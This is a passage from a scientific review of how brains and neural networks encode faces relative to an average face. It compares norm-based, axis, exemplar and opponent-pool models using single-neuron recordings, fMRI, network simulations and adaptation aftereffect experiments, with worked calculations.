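Changing m changes only the constant in brackets. Evidence for an origin therefore has to come from nonlinear responses, such as V-shaped tuning, in which a neuron fires least for the average face and more for faces on either side of it.

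A well-chosen reference can make directions much more useful. *Multi-Domain Norm-Referenced Encoding Enables Data Efficient Transfer Learning of Facial Expression Recognition* (Stettler, Lappe and colleagues, 2023) considers the case where a change of head shape shifts all the vectors for facial expressions by the same amount. A boundary between two expressions fitted to human heads is then in the wrong place for cartoon heads, even though the expression directions are still correct. The paper's system subtracts a separate reference for each head shape before it projects onto the expression directions. After training on 12 images, it classified 92% of expressions correctly on a set of cartoon characters, while an earlier model trained on 43,000 images reached 89%. But the system was given a reference image of each character, and its inputs, the positions of facial landmarks, were designed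 to shift in similar ways on different heads. The result therefore shows how much a reference helps when the directions already agree, not that networks arrange their features this way on their own.

### Firing that grows with distance from the average

*Physiologically inspired neural model for the encoding of face spaces* (Giese and Leopold, 2005) analysed recordings from 157 neurons in the front part of the macaque inferotemporal cortex, the region of the temporal lobe that contains the face patches. The stimuli came from a face model built from laser scans of 200 heads. The average face combined 50 female faces. Four female faces that people found very different from each other were then morphed to weaken or exaggerate their deviation from that average. All the faces had the same skin texture, so only their shape varied. Between 200 and 300 milliseconds after a face appeared, firing increased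 with the face's deviation from the average in 78% of the tuning curves.

That is more than linear axis cells should produce. If their axes point evenly in all directions, exaggerating a face should raise firing in about half of them and lower it in the rest.

Giese and Leopold compared the recordings with two simulated populations. In the exemplar version, each unit stored one of 49 ordinary male faces. In the norm-based version, a unit's response depended on a face's deviation d from the average and on the angle θ between d and the unit's preferred direction:

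response = C × |d| × ((1 + cos θ)/2)^ν

C is a constant, |d| is the length of the deviation, and ν sets how sharply the unit is tuned to its preferred direction. Values of ν between 1 and 1.5 fitted the data reasonably well. At ν = 1, the formula is C/2 times the sum of the face's distance from the average and its projection on the preferred direction, so the unit combines an axis cell with a detector of distinctiveness.

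The norm-based units produced rising curves 76% of the time and predicted 63% of the variance in the measured curves. The exemplar units produced rising curves only 29% of the time, and their predictions were very poor. However, this rules out only exemplar cells that store ordinary faces, because, as Giese and Leopold point out, norm-based coding is mathematically equivalent to storing exaggerated faces. The two simulations also did about equally well on morphs that ran from one face to another without passing through the average, so those results couldn't be used to choose between them.

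Norm-based units differ most from axis cells at right angles to the preferred direction, where their firing should rise on both sides of the average instead of staying flat. Chang and Tsao's grid of faces was centred on the average face, so it can test this prediction. At ν = 1, a norm-based unit's firing would vary about a third as much along the orthogonal axis as along the preferred one, far more than the 8.5% they measured. The two sets of recordings therefore conflict, though differences in electrode placement may explain part of the conflict.

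### Suppression after the first response

The timing of the measurements may also matter. Koyano, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Suppression of Average Facial Structure Shapes Neural Tuning*, recorded single neurons in three macaque face patches, including AM, using photorealistic faces at many identity strengths. The neurons' initial burst of firing was not tuned around the average face. That tuning emerged afterwards, when sustained firing dropped selectively for faces close to the average. According to Stettler and colleagues, it emerges about 100 milliseconds after the face appears, well before the window that Giese and Leopold analysed.

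As firing to near-average faces dropped, spikes became more synchronised across the population. Koyano and colleagues interpret this as a sign that other neurons inhibit the response. In control experiments, they found that short-term adaptation to recently shown similar faces did not explain the drop. In a commentary in *Neuroscience*, Freiwald and Hosoya (2021) describe the finding as a shift over time from one way of ordering faces by similarity to another. The same cells might then fit an axis model early in the response and a norm-based model later.

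*Comparing visual responses in frontal versus temporal cortex macaque face patch neurons* (Gregg, Koyano and colleagues, 2026) again found V-shaped tuning, in two temporal and two frontal patches of two macaques. The animals saw human and macaque faces ranging from anti-faces through near-average faces to caricatures. In a preliminary analysis, local features such as the eyes influenced neurons more strongly in the temporal patches than in the frontal ones.

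This sensitivity to single parts, which Waidmann and colleagues had already found in AM, makes it harder to say what the cells compare with the average. Moving a whole face towards the average also moves its eyes towards average eyes, so a cell that responds only to eyes could appear to compare the whole face with the average. Researchers could check this by morphing one part at a time with the rest of the face fixed.

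### Distance from the average in human brain scans

Functional MRI measures changes in blood flow in small volumes called voxels, each containing a great many neurons. *Adjudicating between face-coding models with individual-face fMRI responses* (Carlin and Kriegeskorte, 2017) used it to study how 10 people's brains represent faces at different distances and directions from the average. For each person, the researchers chose a randomly oriented plane through the average face in a PCA space. They placed 12 faces on it, along four directions 60 degrees apart, at 30%, 100% and 170% of the mean distance of real faces from the average. Each face appeared in two views, making 24 stimuli.

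Distances in the PCA space correlated 0.83 with people's judgments of how different the faces looked, but only 0.17 with differences between activity patterns in the fusiform face area, a face-selective region on the underside of the brain. Noise in the scans did not fully explain the lower correlation. A step directly away from the average face changed the brain patterns more than an equal step that kept the distance from the average constant. This happened in all 10 people, and their judgments showed a weaker version of the same effect. The brain patterns also distinguished faces that were equally far from the average but in different directions, both among typical faces and among caricatures.

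Overall activity in the fusiform face area also rose with distance from the average. Carlin and Kriegeskorte showed that a population of ramp-tuned neurons can produce the same rise, so it does not necessarily mean that neurons there encode distinctiveness.

### How ramps add up to a V

Their ramp model has 1,000 units with randomly chosen preferred directions. Each unit's response y depends only on the face's position x along its own direction:

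y = 1/(1 + exp((o − x)/s))

The offset o is the position at which the response reaches half its maximum, and s sets how gradual the ramp is. The model then simulates a voxel by moving every unit's response part of the way towards the population average.

Four ramps are enough to show the effect. Suppose they point right, left, up and down in a two-dimensional face space, with o = 2, s = 1 and a maximum of 100 spikes per second. The table shows what happens as a face moves from left to right through the average.

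| Face's position | Right ramp | Left ramp | Up ramp | Down ramp | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | 88 | 12 | 12 | 28 |
| −2 | 2 | 50 | 12 | 12 | 19 |
| 0 (average face) | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 50 | 2 | 12 | 12 | 19 |
| 4 | 88 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 28 |

Each ramp rises steadily, falls steadily or stays flat, and none of the four units measures distance from the average face. But the mean of the ramps is lowest at that face and rises on both sides of it. It also rises along the diagonals, reaching 35 at a distance of 4.

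The effect depends on the ramps being curved. Straight ramps pointing in opposite directions cancel out, and so do S-shaped ramps with an offset of zero, because one falls by exactly as much as the other rises. With an offset above zero, the average face falls on the lower part of each curve, where the curve bends upwards. Moving away from the average then raises the response on one ramp more than it lowers the response on the opposite one. The curvature can also help explain why Giese and Leopold found mostly rising curves, since a cell that fires very little for the average face can't fire much less for other faces.

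The average face still has a special position in this population because every ramp's offset is the same distance from it. If all the offsets were measured from another face, the minimum would move to that face. The arrangement of its cells' thresholds can therefore give an axis code a reference point, even if no single cell has V-shaped tuning.

Norm-based and axis accounts make similar predictions for any measurement that averages over cells, such as fMRI. Recording one cell along a line from an anti-face through the average face to a caricature separates them. The axis account predicts a ramp, which changes in one direction, while the norm-based account predicts a V-shaped response, which falls and then rises. The single-neuron tuning that Koyano and colleagues report is therefore stronger evidence for a norm than any fMRI result, although a cell could also produce a V-shaped response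 by adding the outputs of opposing ramps.

Carlin and Kriegeskorte found that the ramp model fitted responses in the fusiform face area about as well as the noise in the data allowed. An exemplar model with stored faces clustered around the average predicted the differences between response patterns comparably well, but it wrongly predicted that overall activity would be lower for faces further from the average. When they made stored faces more common far from the average, the model predicted the patterns much worse.

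But a model with no features specific to faces did as well as the ramps. It consists of Gabor filters, which respond to edges of a certain orientation and size at a certain place in an image. Its overall response also rose with distance from the average, probably because unusual faces have more local contrast, even though the researchers had matched the images for overall brightness and contrast. A brain region that responds more to scenes than to faces had somewhat similar patterns, and Elson and colleagues found that extreme caricatures activate cortex that responds selectively to objects. More activity for distinctive faces is therefore weak evidence for a reference face. Carlin and Kriegeskorte suggested showing faces on textured backgrounds to distinguish the two models, since the filters respond to the background as well as the face.

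### Caricatures in a video-prediction network

Image contrast caused the same difficulty in an early attempt to find norm-based coding in a neural network. In *A neural network trained to predict future video frames mimics critical properties*, Lotter, Kreiman and Cox (2018) studied PredNet, a four-layer network that learns to predict the next frame of a video. They trained it on 16,000 sequences of rotating computer-generated faces, then measured its average response to 200 new faces at different levels of caricature.

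The response rose with the level of caricature, and it rose more steeply than before training. However, it already rose in the untrained network, whose weights were random. Lotter and colleagues attribute this to the higher contrast and sharper edges of caricatures. Only the increase due to training can be evidence of a learned reference, and several comparisons suggest that experience with faces affects it:

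- Training on the same faces as still images produced a weaker effect.
- Training on video from a camera mounted on a car weakened the preference for caricatures.
- Training on rotating faces that varied half as much produced an even stronger preference.

The last comparison is the most informative, because a caricature of a given size is more unusual for a network that has seen only a narrow range of faces. VGG16, an image-classification network, behaved similarly. Its preference for caricatures weakened when it was trained on ordinary photographs and grew when it was trained to judge whether two images showed the same face.

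PredNet's design makes a V-shaped average likely. The units that Lotter and colleagues measured encode prediction errors, with some responding when the input is above the prediction and others when it is below. Their responses add up to the size of the error, which is zero when the prediction is right and grows as the input moves away from it in either direction. The two kinds of unit are an extreme version of the opposing ramps in the table, with sharp bends instead of smooth curves.

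The published curves average over all the units in each layer and then over the layers, so they don't show how single units are tuned. They also don't show whether the network's reference is the average of its training faces. To test this, one could train two copies of the network on populations with different average faces and check whether the minimum response moves with the average. A shift would also rule out image contrast as the explanation, because both copies could be tested on the same images.

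### Which average?

The average of an experimenter's scans may differ from any average in the viewer's brain. Giese and Leopold suggest that a brain could estimate its norm by slowly averaging its inputs over many faces, so the norm would depend on which faces someone has seen. Dakin and Omigie describe a similar explanation for why people have difficulty telling apart members of other ethnic groups, whose faces would form a cluster some distance from the viewer's own average.

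The choice of faces in an experiment can also make the average face appear to be a norm. If the faces are spaced evenly around the average face, it is also the average of the faces the viewer has recently seen, so weaker responses to it may be due to adaptation. Carlin and Kriegeskorte reduced this risk by placing their faces on only half of a circle, so that the average of the set was not the average face.

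Face perception may use more than one reference point. Guy and Yovel (2025), in *Identity-based face typicality influences the norm-based face space of face identity*, asked one group of participants how typical each photograph was of a familiar person, and other groups how much the face would stand out in a crowd. People who knew the faces rated the more typical photographs as more distinctive, even after controlling for ratings from people who didn't know them. This suggests that an average of one person's appearances affects how different that person seems from everyone else. The result fits several reference points better than a single one, though ratings can't show how the brain stores them.

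Even if the brain uses a single average face, it could represent that face in two ways. Two groups of neurons with opposite preferences could respond to it equally, or a separate group could respond most strongly to the average face. *Coding Facial Identity* (Jeffery, Burton and colleagues, 2016) favours the separate group, based on adaptation experiments. The macaque neurons with V-shaped tuning, by contrast, fire least for the average face.

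## What adaptation aftereffects can and cannot show

Researchers can rarely record from single neurons in people, so much of the evidence about how humans code faces comes from adaptation. Someone looks at one face, the adaptor, for seconds or minutes and then judges another. If neurons that respond strongly to the adaptor respond less afterwards, the change in how the next face looks, called an aftereffect, gives clues about how those neurons are tuned. Inferring the code from an aftereffect requires a model of the neurons, and quite different models can predict the same aftereffects. Many psychologists have nonetheless taken the results as proof that people code faces relative to an average.

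### Distorted faces

In *Figural aftereffects in the perception of faces*, Webster and MacLin (1999) expanded or contracted photographs of faces around a point on the nose. They varied horizontal and vertical distortion separately from −1 to +1, which gave a grid of pictures with the original in the middle. Observers learned the original face, looked at a distorted version for five minutes, and then searched the grid for the picture that looked most like the original. After looking at an expanded face, they saw the original as too contracted, so they chose a slightly expanded picture. Another 27 people, who did not know which picture was the original, rated pictures as normal or distorted, and their ratings shifted the same way.

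Adapting to faces with a distortion of 0.64 shifted people's choices for the undistorted face by 0.24 on average, but adapting to the undistorted face shifted their choices for distorted faces by only 0.04. The distorted adaptors also began to look less distorted as people viewed them, and some observers eventually rated even a strongly distorted face as normal.

Adaptation to size works differently from adaptation to faces. After a viewer adapts to one size, larger things look even larger and smaller things look even smaller, but the adapting size itself looks unchanged. Because of this difference, Webster and MacLin suggested that some faces act as a neutral point, as white does for colour, and that adaptation moves this point towards the faces the viewer has been looking at.

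### Paths through the average and around it

*The Importance of Formalizing Computational Models of Face Adaptation Aftereffects* (Ross and Palmeri, 2016) describes a 2001 experiment that replaced these arbitrary distortions with anti-faces. Participants learned to identify four faces, called Adam, Jim, John and Henry. They then named test faces on the lines running from each of the four, through the average face, to its anti-face. Without adaptation, they were equally likely to give the average face any of the four names. After looking at anti-Adam for a few seconds, they tended to call the average face Adam.

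After five seconds of adapting to an anti-face, people identified the average face as the opposite person more than 60% of the time, up from the chance level of 25%. Before adaptation, people needed an identity strength of about 11% to recognise a face. Adapting to that face's anti-face lowered the threshold by 12.5 percentage points, so they could recognise Adam in a face slightly on anti-Adam's side of the average. Adapting to someone else's anti-face made Adam harder to recognise.

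This result alone doesn't show that the average is special. The average face lies between Adam and anti-Adam, so anything that pushes perception away from anti-Adam makes the average look more like Adam. Rhodes and Jeffery controlled for this in 2006 by comparing paths that run through the average with paths that miss it, while matching how different the adaptor and the target looked.

For example, if the average face is at (0, 0) and a target is at (5, 0), the target's anti-face is at (−5, 0). A face at (−3, 6) is also 10 units from the target, but the straight path between them misses the average by 3 units. If adaptation pushed perception away from the adaptor by an amount that depended only on distance, adapting to either face should help people recognise the target equally. Rhodes and Jeffery found lower recognition thresholds on paths through the average, and concluded that the face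 code must refer to an average face.

### The two-pool model

The usual explanation has two pools of neurons for each dimension of face space, with opposite preferences. Let x be a face's position on the dimension, with the average face at 0:

right pool = 1/(1 + e^−x)

left pool = 1/(1 + e^x)

Both pools respond at 0.5 to the average face, so equal responses indicate an average face. The right pool's response divided by the left pool's is e^x, so a later stage can recover x by taking the logarithm of the ratio.

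Now suppose that adaptation reduces each pool's gain by 0.3 times its response to the adaptor. An adaptor at 2 produces responses of 0.88 and 0.12, which leave gains of 0.74 on the right and 0.96 on the left. The face that now looks average is the one for which the two weakened responses are equal:

neutral point = ln(left gain / right gain) = ln(0.964/0.736) = 0.27

All other faces shift by the same amount. The average face looks like one at −0.27, and the adaptor looks like one at 1.73. This matches Webster and MacLin's finding that a distorted face looks less distorted after adaptation. An adaptor at 0 weakens both pools equally, so no face shifts, which matches the asymmetry they found.

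The main alternative has many narrow channels, each responding most to one position. In this example, the preferred positions are closely and evenly spaced, each channel has a bell-shaped response with a standard deviation of 1, and the channels lose gain by the same rule. If perception averages the preferred positions, weighted by the channels' responses, the perceived position of the average face shifts away from the adaptor as follows.

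| Adaptor's position | Shift with two pools | Shift with narrow channels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.36 | 0.00 |

The two-pool shift levels off and never exceeds ln(1/0.7), or about 0.36. The narrow-channel shift rises and then falls, because a distant adaptor weakens only channels that don't help code the average face. Narrow channels also produce local repulsion, in which the adaptor itself looks unchanged but faces on both sides of it appear shifted away from it.

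### How aftereffects grow

Susilo, McKone and Edwards (2010), in *What shape are the neural response functions underlying opponent coding*, measured how the aftereffect grows as the eyes in a face are raised. They raised the eyes in photographs by up to 50 pixels, about 15% of head height and far outside the normal range. Four observers adapted to these faces and then judged whether the eyes of other people were too high or too low. The aftereffect grew linearly up to the most distorted faces, and a straight line fitted each observer's results well (R² between 0.91 and 0.98). Lowering the mouth gave the same result.

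This is evidence against narrow channels, but the S-shaped pools in the table don't fit either, because their effect levels off. Straight ramps do fit, because if the pools respond at 0.5 + kx and 0.5 − kx and lose gain by the same rule, the neutral point always moves 18% of the way towards the adaptor. Straight ramps should also make a given change in eye height equally visible anywhere on the scale, and another 18 participants detected a five-pixel difference about equally well for normal and bizarre faces.

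Aftereffects for whole identities follow a different curve. In *Beyond opponent coding of facial identity* (2018), they rose sharply as the adaptors became more extreme, then levelled off without falling. In *Face identity aftereffects increase monotonically with adaptor extremity*, McKone, Jeffrey and colleagues found that aftereffects grow across the range of natural faces but not beyond it.

Researchers disagree more about how the brain codes gender. Zhao, Seriès, Hancock and Bednar reported in 2011 that gender aftereffects first grow and then shrink as the adaptor becomes more strongly male or female, and they inferred that the brain uses many channels. Pond, Kloth and colleagues defend the two-pool account in *Aftereffects support opponent coding of face gender*. Susilo and colleagues accept that the evidence favours many channels for head orientation and gaze direction. A finding about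 eye height therefore can't be assumed to apply to the whole face code.

### Stored faces can imitate a norm

Most of these inferences rest on sketches with one or two dimensions, but Ross, Deroche and Palmeri simulated the experiments. All their models received each face as a vector with many dimensions and learned to name the four targets in the same way. The models differed only in the middle layer, which contained stored faces, two-pool units, or the norm-based units that Giese and Leopold had fitted to macaque neurons. Adaptation temporarily lowered each unit's maximum response according to how similar its preferred face was to the adaptor.

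All three models reproduced the anti-face results. The stored-face model, which has no norm, and the norm-based two-pool model also reproduced the advantage for paths through the average, which psychologists had treated as the signature of norm-based coding. Giese and Leopold's model, also norm-based, did not reproduce this advantage. Ross and Palmeri report that these outcomes held across a wide range of settings.

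Stored faces can do this because they cluster around the average. In a one-dimensional calculation, the stored faces follow a normal distribution around the average with a standard deviation of 1, and each one's unit responds over a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The gain rule is the same as before, and the perceived position is again the weighted average of the preferred positions, on the scale that was correct before adaptation. The table shows how far each test face appears to move after an adaptor at 2.

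| Test face | Two pools | Narrow, evenly spaced channels | Broad, clustered stored faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.27 | −0.01 | −0.35 |
| 0 (average) | −0.27 | −0.08 | −0.37 |
| 2 (adaptor) | −0.27 | 0 | −0.35 |
| 4 | −0.27 | +0.08 | −0.31 |

The three models measure shifts on different scales, so only the patterns can be compared. The stored-face model produces an almost uniform shift, even at the adaptor, although none of its units compares a face with an average. It also produces an asymmetry like the one Webster and MacLin found. Adapting to the average face moves a face at 2 by only 0.12, a third of the shift when the two faces swap roles.

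Ross and Palmeri point out that tuning this broad becomes more selective as the number of dimensions grows, because a unit that covers a good part of each dimension covers only a small part of the whole space. In one dimension, such tuning looks useless because every unit responds to most faces.

Emery and Webster, in *Inferring the neural representation of faces from adaptation aftereffects*, reach a related conclusion by varying the number of channels, their width and how a later stage reads them. In some cases, whether a model behaves like a norm-based or an exemplar code depends less on the number of channels than on whether the later stage compares their relative activity or uses the position each channel stands for, so the same neurons could give either pattern.

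### A channel for the average itself

A second experiment in *Beyond opponent coding of facial identity* tested whether a separate channel responds most to the average face. It measured the range of faces that people identify as the average. Alternating between adaptors widened this range, while adapting to the average face narrowed it.

Two pools alone don't easily explain this. In the model above, an adaptor at 4 drives the pools at 0.98 and 0.02, and an adaptor at −4 does the reverse. Alternating between the two adaptors drives each pool at 0.5 on average, as the average face does. Adapting to the alternating pair and adapting to the average face therefore both reduce each pool's gain by 15%, so they can't have opposite effects on which faces look average.

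A third channel tuned to the average solves the problem. Adapting to the average weakens that channel, so fewer faces count as average, while alternating adaptation weakens the other two channels, so more do. The three-channel model fitted the combined data best. But a two-channel model also fitted very well if it allowed people to change how strictly they judged a face to be average, so the evidence for a third channel depends on ruling out such changes.

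### Disagreement over facial age

Storrs and Arnold doubted that all face aftereffects come from a shifting norm. *Not all face aftereffects are equal* (2012) questioned whether gender and distortion aftereffects have the same basis, and their 2015 paper made a broader claim in its title, *Face aftereffects involve local repulsion, not renormalization*. Distinguishing local repulsion from a shifting norm requires measuring how the appearance of the adaptor, and of faces more extreme than it, changes, which is difficult when people can only answer "male" or "female".

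Age is easier to measure because people can give a number. In *Adding Years to Your Life (or at Least Looking Like It)*, O'Neil, Mac and colleagues (2014) asked students to estimate the ages of 80 faces, aged 18 to 89, before and after adapting to ten faces with an average age of about 34 or ten with an average age of 65. Faces of all ages looked about 2 years older after students adapted to the younger faces, and about 2.6 years younger after they adapted to the older ones. A separate group adapted to faces aged about 47, which that group's own ratings placed at the boundary between "young" and "old", and showed no significant shift.

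In *Facial Age Aftereffects Provide Some Evidence for Local Repulsion*, Storrs (2015) reanalysed the data and objected that a straight line explained less than 2% of the variance in the aftereffects. This is a weak objection to renormalisation, which predicts a uniform shift and therefore a horizontal line. The percentage measures only how much better a sloped line fits than the average shift, so renormalisation predicts a value near zero.

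Her comparison with a local-repulsion curve is more serious. The curve fitted about as well as the line for young and middle-aged adaptors, and it fitted clearly better for old ones, even after a penalty for its extra parameter.

O'Neil, Mac and colleagues (2015) replied in *Model Fitting Versus Curve Fitting* that Storrs had let the curve take impossible values. The age at which repulsion changed direction was minus 5 years for the young adaptors and 79 for the old adaptors, well above their average age. When they fixed this point at the adaptor's age and required the same strength and width in every condition, renormalisation had the smaller typical error (2.66 years against 2.90). A model with no aftereffect had an error of 3.08, so neither account explains much about individual faces.

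However, the fixed point depends on the channels being evenly spread. If the stored faces are clustered instead, the turning point lies beyond the adaptor. In the calculation above, it is five times as far from the average as the adaptor is, so nearly all real faces shift the same way. The age data fit a uniform shift better than narrow local repulsion, but they don't exclude a broad exemplar code. O'Neil and colleagues accept that the two kinds of model differ only by degree, in properties such as the number and width of channels.

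### Training people on a new category

Aftereffects can also show whether learning changes how people encode faces. Soto, Escobar and Salan (2020), in *Adaptation aftereffects reveal how categorization training changes the encoding of face identity*, blended four unfamiliar faces into a grid. One dimension ran between two of the faces, here called Adam and Leo, and the other between the remaining two. Over several hours, participants learned to sort the blends as Adam-like or Leo-like while ignoring the second dimension.

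If training creates a new preferred direction from Adam to Leo, the midpoint between them might become a new reference point. Adapting to Adam should then make the midpoint look more like Leo to trained people than to untrained people. Soto and colleagues found that adapting to either face made the midpoint look more like the other, but by similar amounts in both groups.

After adapting to Adam or Leo, trained people saw the overall average face shift less towards the corresponding anti-face than untrained people did, and slightly more towards the other trained face. Soto and colleagues infer that training altered an existing norm-based code without adding a new dimension.

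The positive results appeared again with modified pictures, but the participants were the same. The absence of an effect at the midpoint is weaker evidence, because the main analysis included only 30 people and could have missed a small effect. Ross and Palmeri's objection also applies here, because an aftereffect centred on the average does not show that the code altered by adaptation was norm-based.

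### Adaptation in networks

An aftereffect doesn't reveal which stage of processing has adapted. Webster and MacLeod describe how Watson and Clifford tried to find out. People adapted to a distorted face tilted 45 degrees one way, then judged a face tilted 45 degrees the other way. The aftereffect turned with the face instead of keeping its orientation on the screen, which suggests that the adaptation occurred at a late stage that represents whole objects. But late stages also inherit changes from earlier ones, and face aftereffects are strongest when the adapting face and the test face fall on the retina in the same way.

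In an artificial network, researchers can inspect every stage, but an ordinary feedforward network has no aftereffects to study. It gives the same activation vector for a photograph regardless of what it processed before. In 2020, Vinken, Boix and Kreiman added the missing memory by making each unit of an image-recognition network suppress itself after activity. *Mechanisms of human dynamic object recognition revealed by sequential deep neural networks* uses a rule of this kind:

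activity = σ(b + Wx − βs)

new s = α × old s + (1 − α) × previous activity

Here b + Wx is the unit's ordinary input, σ replaces negative values with zero, and s is a running average of the unit's past activity. In the model, α is 0.96 and β is 0.7.

Suppose an adaptor gives one unit an input of 1 and an opposing unit an input of 0. With long exposure, suppression of the first unit grows to 0.7 times its activity, so its activity falls from 1 to 0.59. If the average face then gives both units an input of 0.5, the first unit's remaining suppression of 0.41 reduces its response to 0.09, while the second responds at 0.5. The average face therefore resembles the adaptor's opposite. If the first unit stays silent afterwards, its suppression halves in about 17 steps.

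Vinken, Boix and Kreiman found that this self-suppression, passed from layer to layer, was enough to give a network aftereffects like those of human viewers. Self-suppression is therefore a plausible mechanism for aftereffects, but the finding doesn't identify the code, because the researchers choose the rule. *Noisy models of the ventral stream reveal the impact of recurrence* sets β to only 0.06 in a related model, and a negative β would make recent activity strengthen a unit's response instead of weakening it.

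Such networks are more useful for testing the method. Researchers could build one with two opposing pools and another with stored faces, add the same suppression to both, and see which aftereffects distinguish them. They can find out whether an existing network has a reference point by measuring its activation vectors directly, without assuming anything about adaptation.

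## Whether facial attributes are coded independently

The brain could have one direction for eye spacing that applies to all faces, or one for men's faces and another for women's. An attribute direction is much less useful, in a brain or a network, if it holds for only one group of inputs. To test whether groups share a direction, psychologists have mainly used contingent aftereffects, in which a single adaptation session makes faces from two groups look changed in opposite ways.

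### Opposite distortions in two groups

*Absence of Sex-Contingent Gaze Direction Aftereffects Suggests a Limit to Contingencies* (Kloth, Rhodes and Schweinberger, 2015) traces the method to a 2004 experiment by Rhodes and colleagues. People watched upright faces with expanded features alternate with upside-down faces with contracted features, then judged undistorted faces both ways up. The researchers reasoned that if the same neurons coded all the faces, the opposite distortions would cancel out. Instead, upright faces looked contracted and upside-down faces looked expanded.

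In *Sex-contingent face after-effects suggest distinct neural populations code male and female faces*, Little, DeBruine and Jones (2005) showed people faces of one sex with widely spaced eyes and faces of the other sex with closely spaced eyes. People's judgments of which faces looked normal then shifted in opposite directions for the two sexes. In two further experiments, people saw faces altered in identity or masculinity. Afterwards they preferred new faces with similar characteristics, but only if the new faces were of the same sex as those they had seen. Little and colleagues concluded that distinct groups of neurons code male and female faces.

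Opposite aftereffects alone don't justify their conclusion, because a code with one shared direction and one reference point could also produce them. Such a code predicts complete cancellation only if adaptation shifts all faces equally. Also, as *Gender in Facial Representations* (Oruç, Guo and Barton, 2011) discusses, if the two codes were fully separate, each sex's aftereffect should be as large as if the other sex had never appeared. A smaller aftereffect means the codes overlap.

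### Between cancellation and separation

A simple model covers the cases in between. Let v₁ be the direction in which a woman's face moves in the viewer's face space when its features expand, and v₂ the direction for a man's face. Both have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is c. The viewer alternates between women's faces expanded by an amount a and men's faces contracted by the same amount. Suppose each kind of adaptor pushes all later faces the opposite way by a fraction k of its own distortion. The total shift is then

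shift = −ka·v₁ + ka·v₂

If the viewer judges how expanded a woman's face looks from its projection on v₁, and a man's from its projection on v₂, the aftereffects are

women: −ka + kac = −ka(1 − c)

men: −kac + ka = +ka(1 − c)

Undistorted women look contracted and undistorted men look expanded, by equal amounts. Adapting to the expanded women alone would shift the appearance of women's faces by −ka and of men's by −kac, so c is also the share of the aftereffect that transfers from one sex to the other.

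| Cosine c | Transfer to the other sex after adapting to one | Aftereffect left after adapting to opposites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 30% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |

If c = 0.7, for example, adapting to expanded women's faces might make a normal woman's face look contracted by 10 units and a normal man's by 7. Adding contracted men's faces to the session takes 7 units off the effect on women's faces, leaving 3. Oruç and colleagues describe the same subtraction without vectors, as the contingent aftereffect being equal to the same-sex aftereffect minus the cross-sex one.

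The model assumes that the effects of the two adaptors add up, that a given adaptor shifts all faces equally, and that both sexes share a reference point. In the facial age data of O'Neil and colleagues, old and young faces shifted about equally, which gives some support to the second assumption. But the researchers mixed men and women in every set of adaptors, so their data can't show whether a shift is equally large in both sexes.

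The model also assumes that the two kinds of adaptor are equally strong. If the contracted men were only half as effective as the expanded women, with c still 0.7, women's faces would shift by 65% of the full aftereffect (1 − 0.35). Men's faces would shift by 20% (0.5 − 0.7), in the same direction as women's faces instead of the opposite direction.

*Interdependent Mechanisms for Processing Gender and Emotion* reports that after people adapted to angry women and happy men, women's faces looked happier and men's looked angrier. Swapping the emotions should have reversed both effects, but although women's faces looked angrier, men's didn't look happier. The model can produce this pattern if angry men's faces cause weaker adaptation than happy women's, though the experiment doesn't establish that they do.

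### The size of the effects

Ng, Ciaramitaro and colleagues (2006), in *Selectivity for the configural cues that identify the gender, ethnicity, and identity*, measured contingent aftereffects for combinations of sex and ethnicity. Five observers adapted for three minutes to a stream of, for example, Asian men and white women, then judged the sex or ethnicity of blended faces. To measure the aftereffect, the researchers found the blend that an observer called Asian half the time after adaptation and checked how often the observer had called it Asian before. One observer had called it Asian 79% of the time, an aftereffect of 29 percentage points. Averaged over all conditions, the observers' aftereffects ranged from 12 to 27 points, with a mean of 18.

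All five showed a significant effect, so people don't code sex and ethnicity completely separately. But to convert the 18 points into a value of c, we would need to know how large the aftereffect would be on the same scale after people adapt to one group alone. According to Oruç and colleagues, experiments that measured both aftereffects found that the contingent one was weaker, which puts c between 0 and 1.

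Jaquet and Rhodes reached a similar position in a 2008 paper whose title describes the coding of male and female faces as "dissociable, but not distinct". They obtained opposite aftereffects by expanding the faces of one sex and contracting those of the other, but attributed these to a mixture of mechanisms, some responding to faces of both sexes and some selective for one.

The published findings don't fit the 1 − c rule neatly, though. Oruç and colleagues cite reports that expression and shape aftereffects transfer completely from one sex to the other. That would mean c = 1, so opposite adaptors should leave no aftereffect. Yet Kloth and colleagues list both expression and distortion among the aftereffects that researchers have made contingent on sex. Perhaps transfer was incomplete, but by too little for the transfer studies to detect. Or alternating between opposites may have an effect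 that adapting to one group does not.

### One average or several

One explanation for contingent aftereffects is that people have several local averages, such as one for men and one for women, and that each shifts towards recently seen faces from its own group. After someone sees men with wide-set eyes and women with close-set eyes, wide-set eyes would look more normal on a man and less normal on a woman. The direction for eye spacing could be the same for both sexes, because this explanation only requires the reference points to differ. Kloth and colleagues interpret the results of Jaquet and Rhodes this way.

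Webster and MacLeod object that if faces were coded relative to local averages, adapting to the overall average face should produce an aftereffect. That face is more feminine than the average man and more masculine than the average woman, so viewing it should shift both local averages. But adapting to it produces no aftereffect. This is a good argument against fully separate averages, although a small shift in each local average would be easy to miss unless an experiment tested men's and women's faces separately.

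Their own proposal needs only one average. Take a plane with sex on the horizontal axis (male is positive) and ethnicity on the vertical axis (Asian is positive). Asian women are at (−1, 1) and white men at (1, −1), so the two groups balance around the average face and don't shift it. Now suppose that viewing them weakens responses along the diagonal that joins them by 20%:

1. An Asian face of ambiguous sex, at (0, 1), is the sum of (−0.5, 0.5) along the diagonal and (0.5, 0.5) at right angles to it.
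2. Adaptation reduces the part along the diagonal to (−0.4, 0.4).
3. The sum is now (0.1, 0.9), so the face looks slightly male.

By the same arithmetic, a white face at (0, −1) moves to (−0.1, −0.9) and looks slightly female. This is a contingent aftereffect even though the sex direction is the same in both ethnic groups. Because c is 1 here, the 1 − c rule would wrongly predict no aftereffect.

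Colour vision works in much this way. After people view a light that alternates between blue and yellow, other hues look rotated away from the blue–yellow axis. The blues and yellows themselves also look less saturated. If the same happened with faces, Asian women in the example above would move from (−1, 1) to (−0.8, 0.8) and look less distinctive. But the evidence for this effect in faces is weak. Webster and MacLeod report that adapting to a mixture of strongly expanded and strongly contracted faces barely reduces how distorted such faces look.

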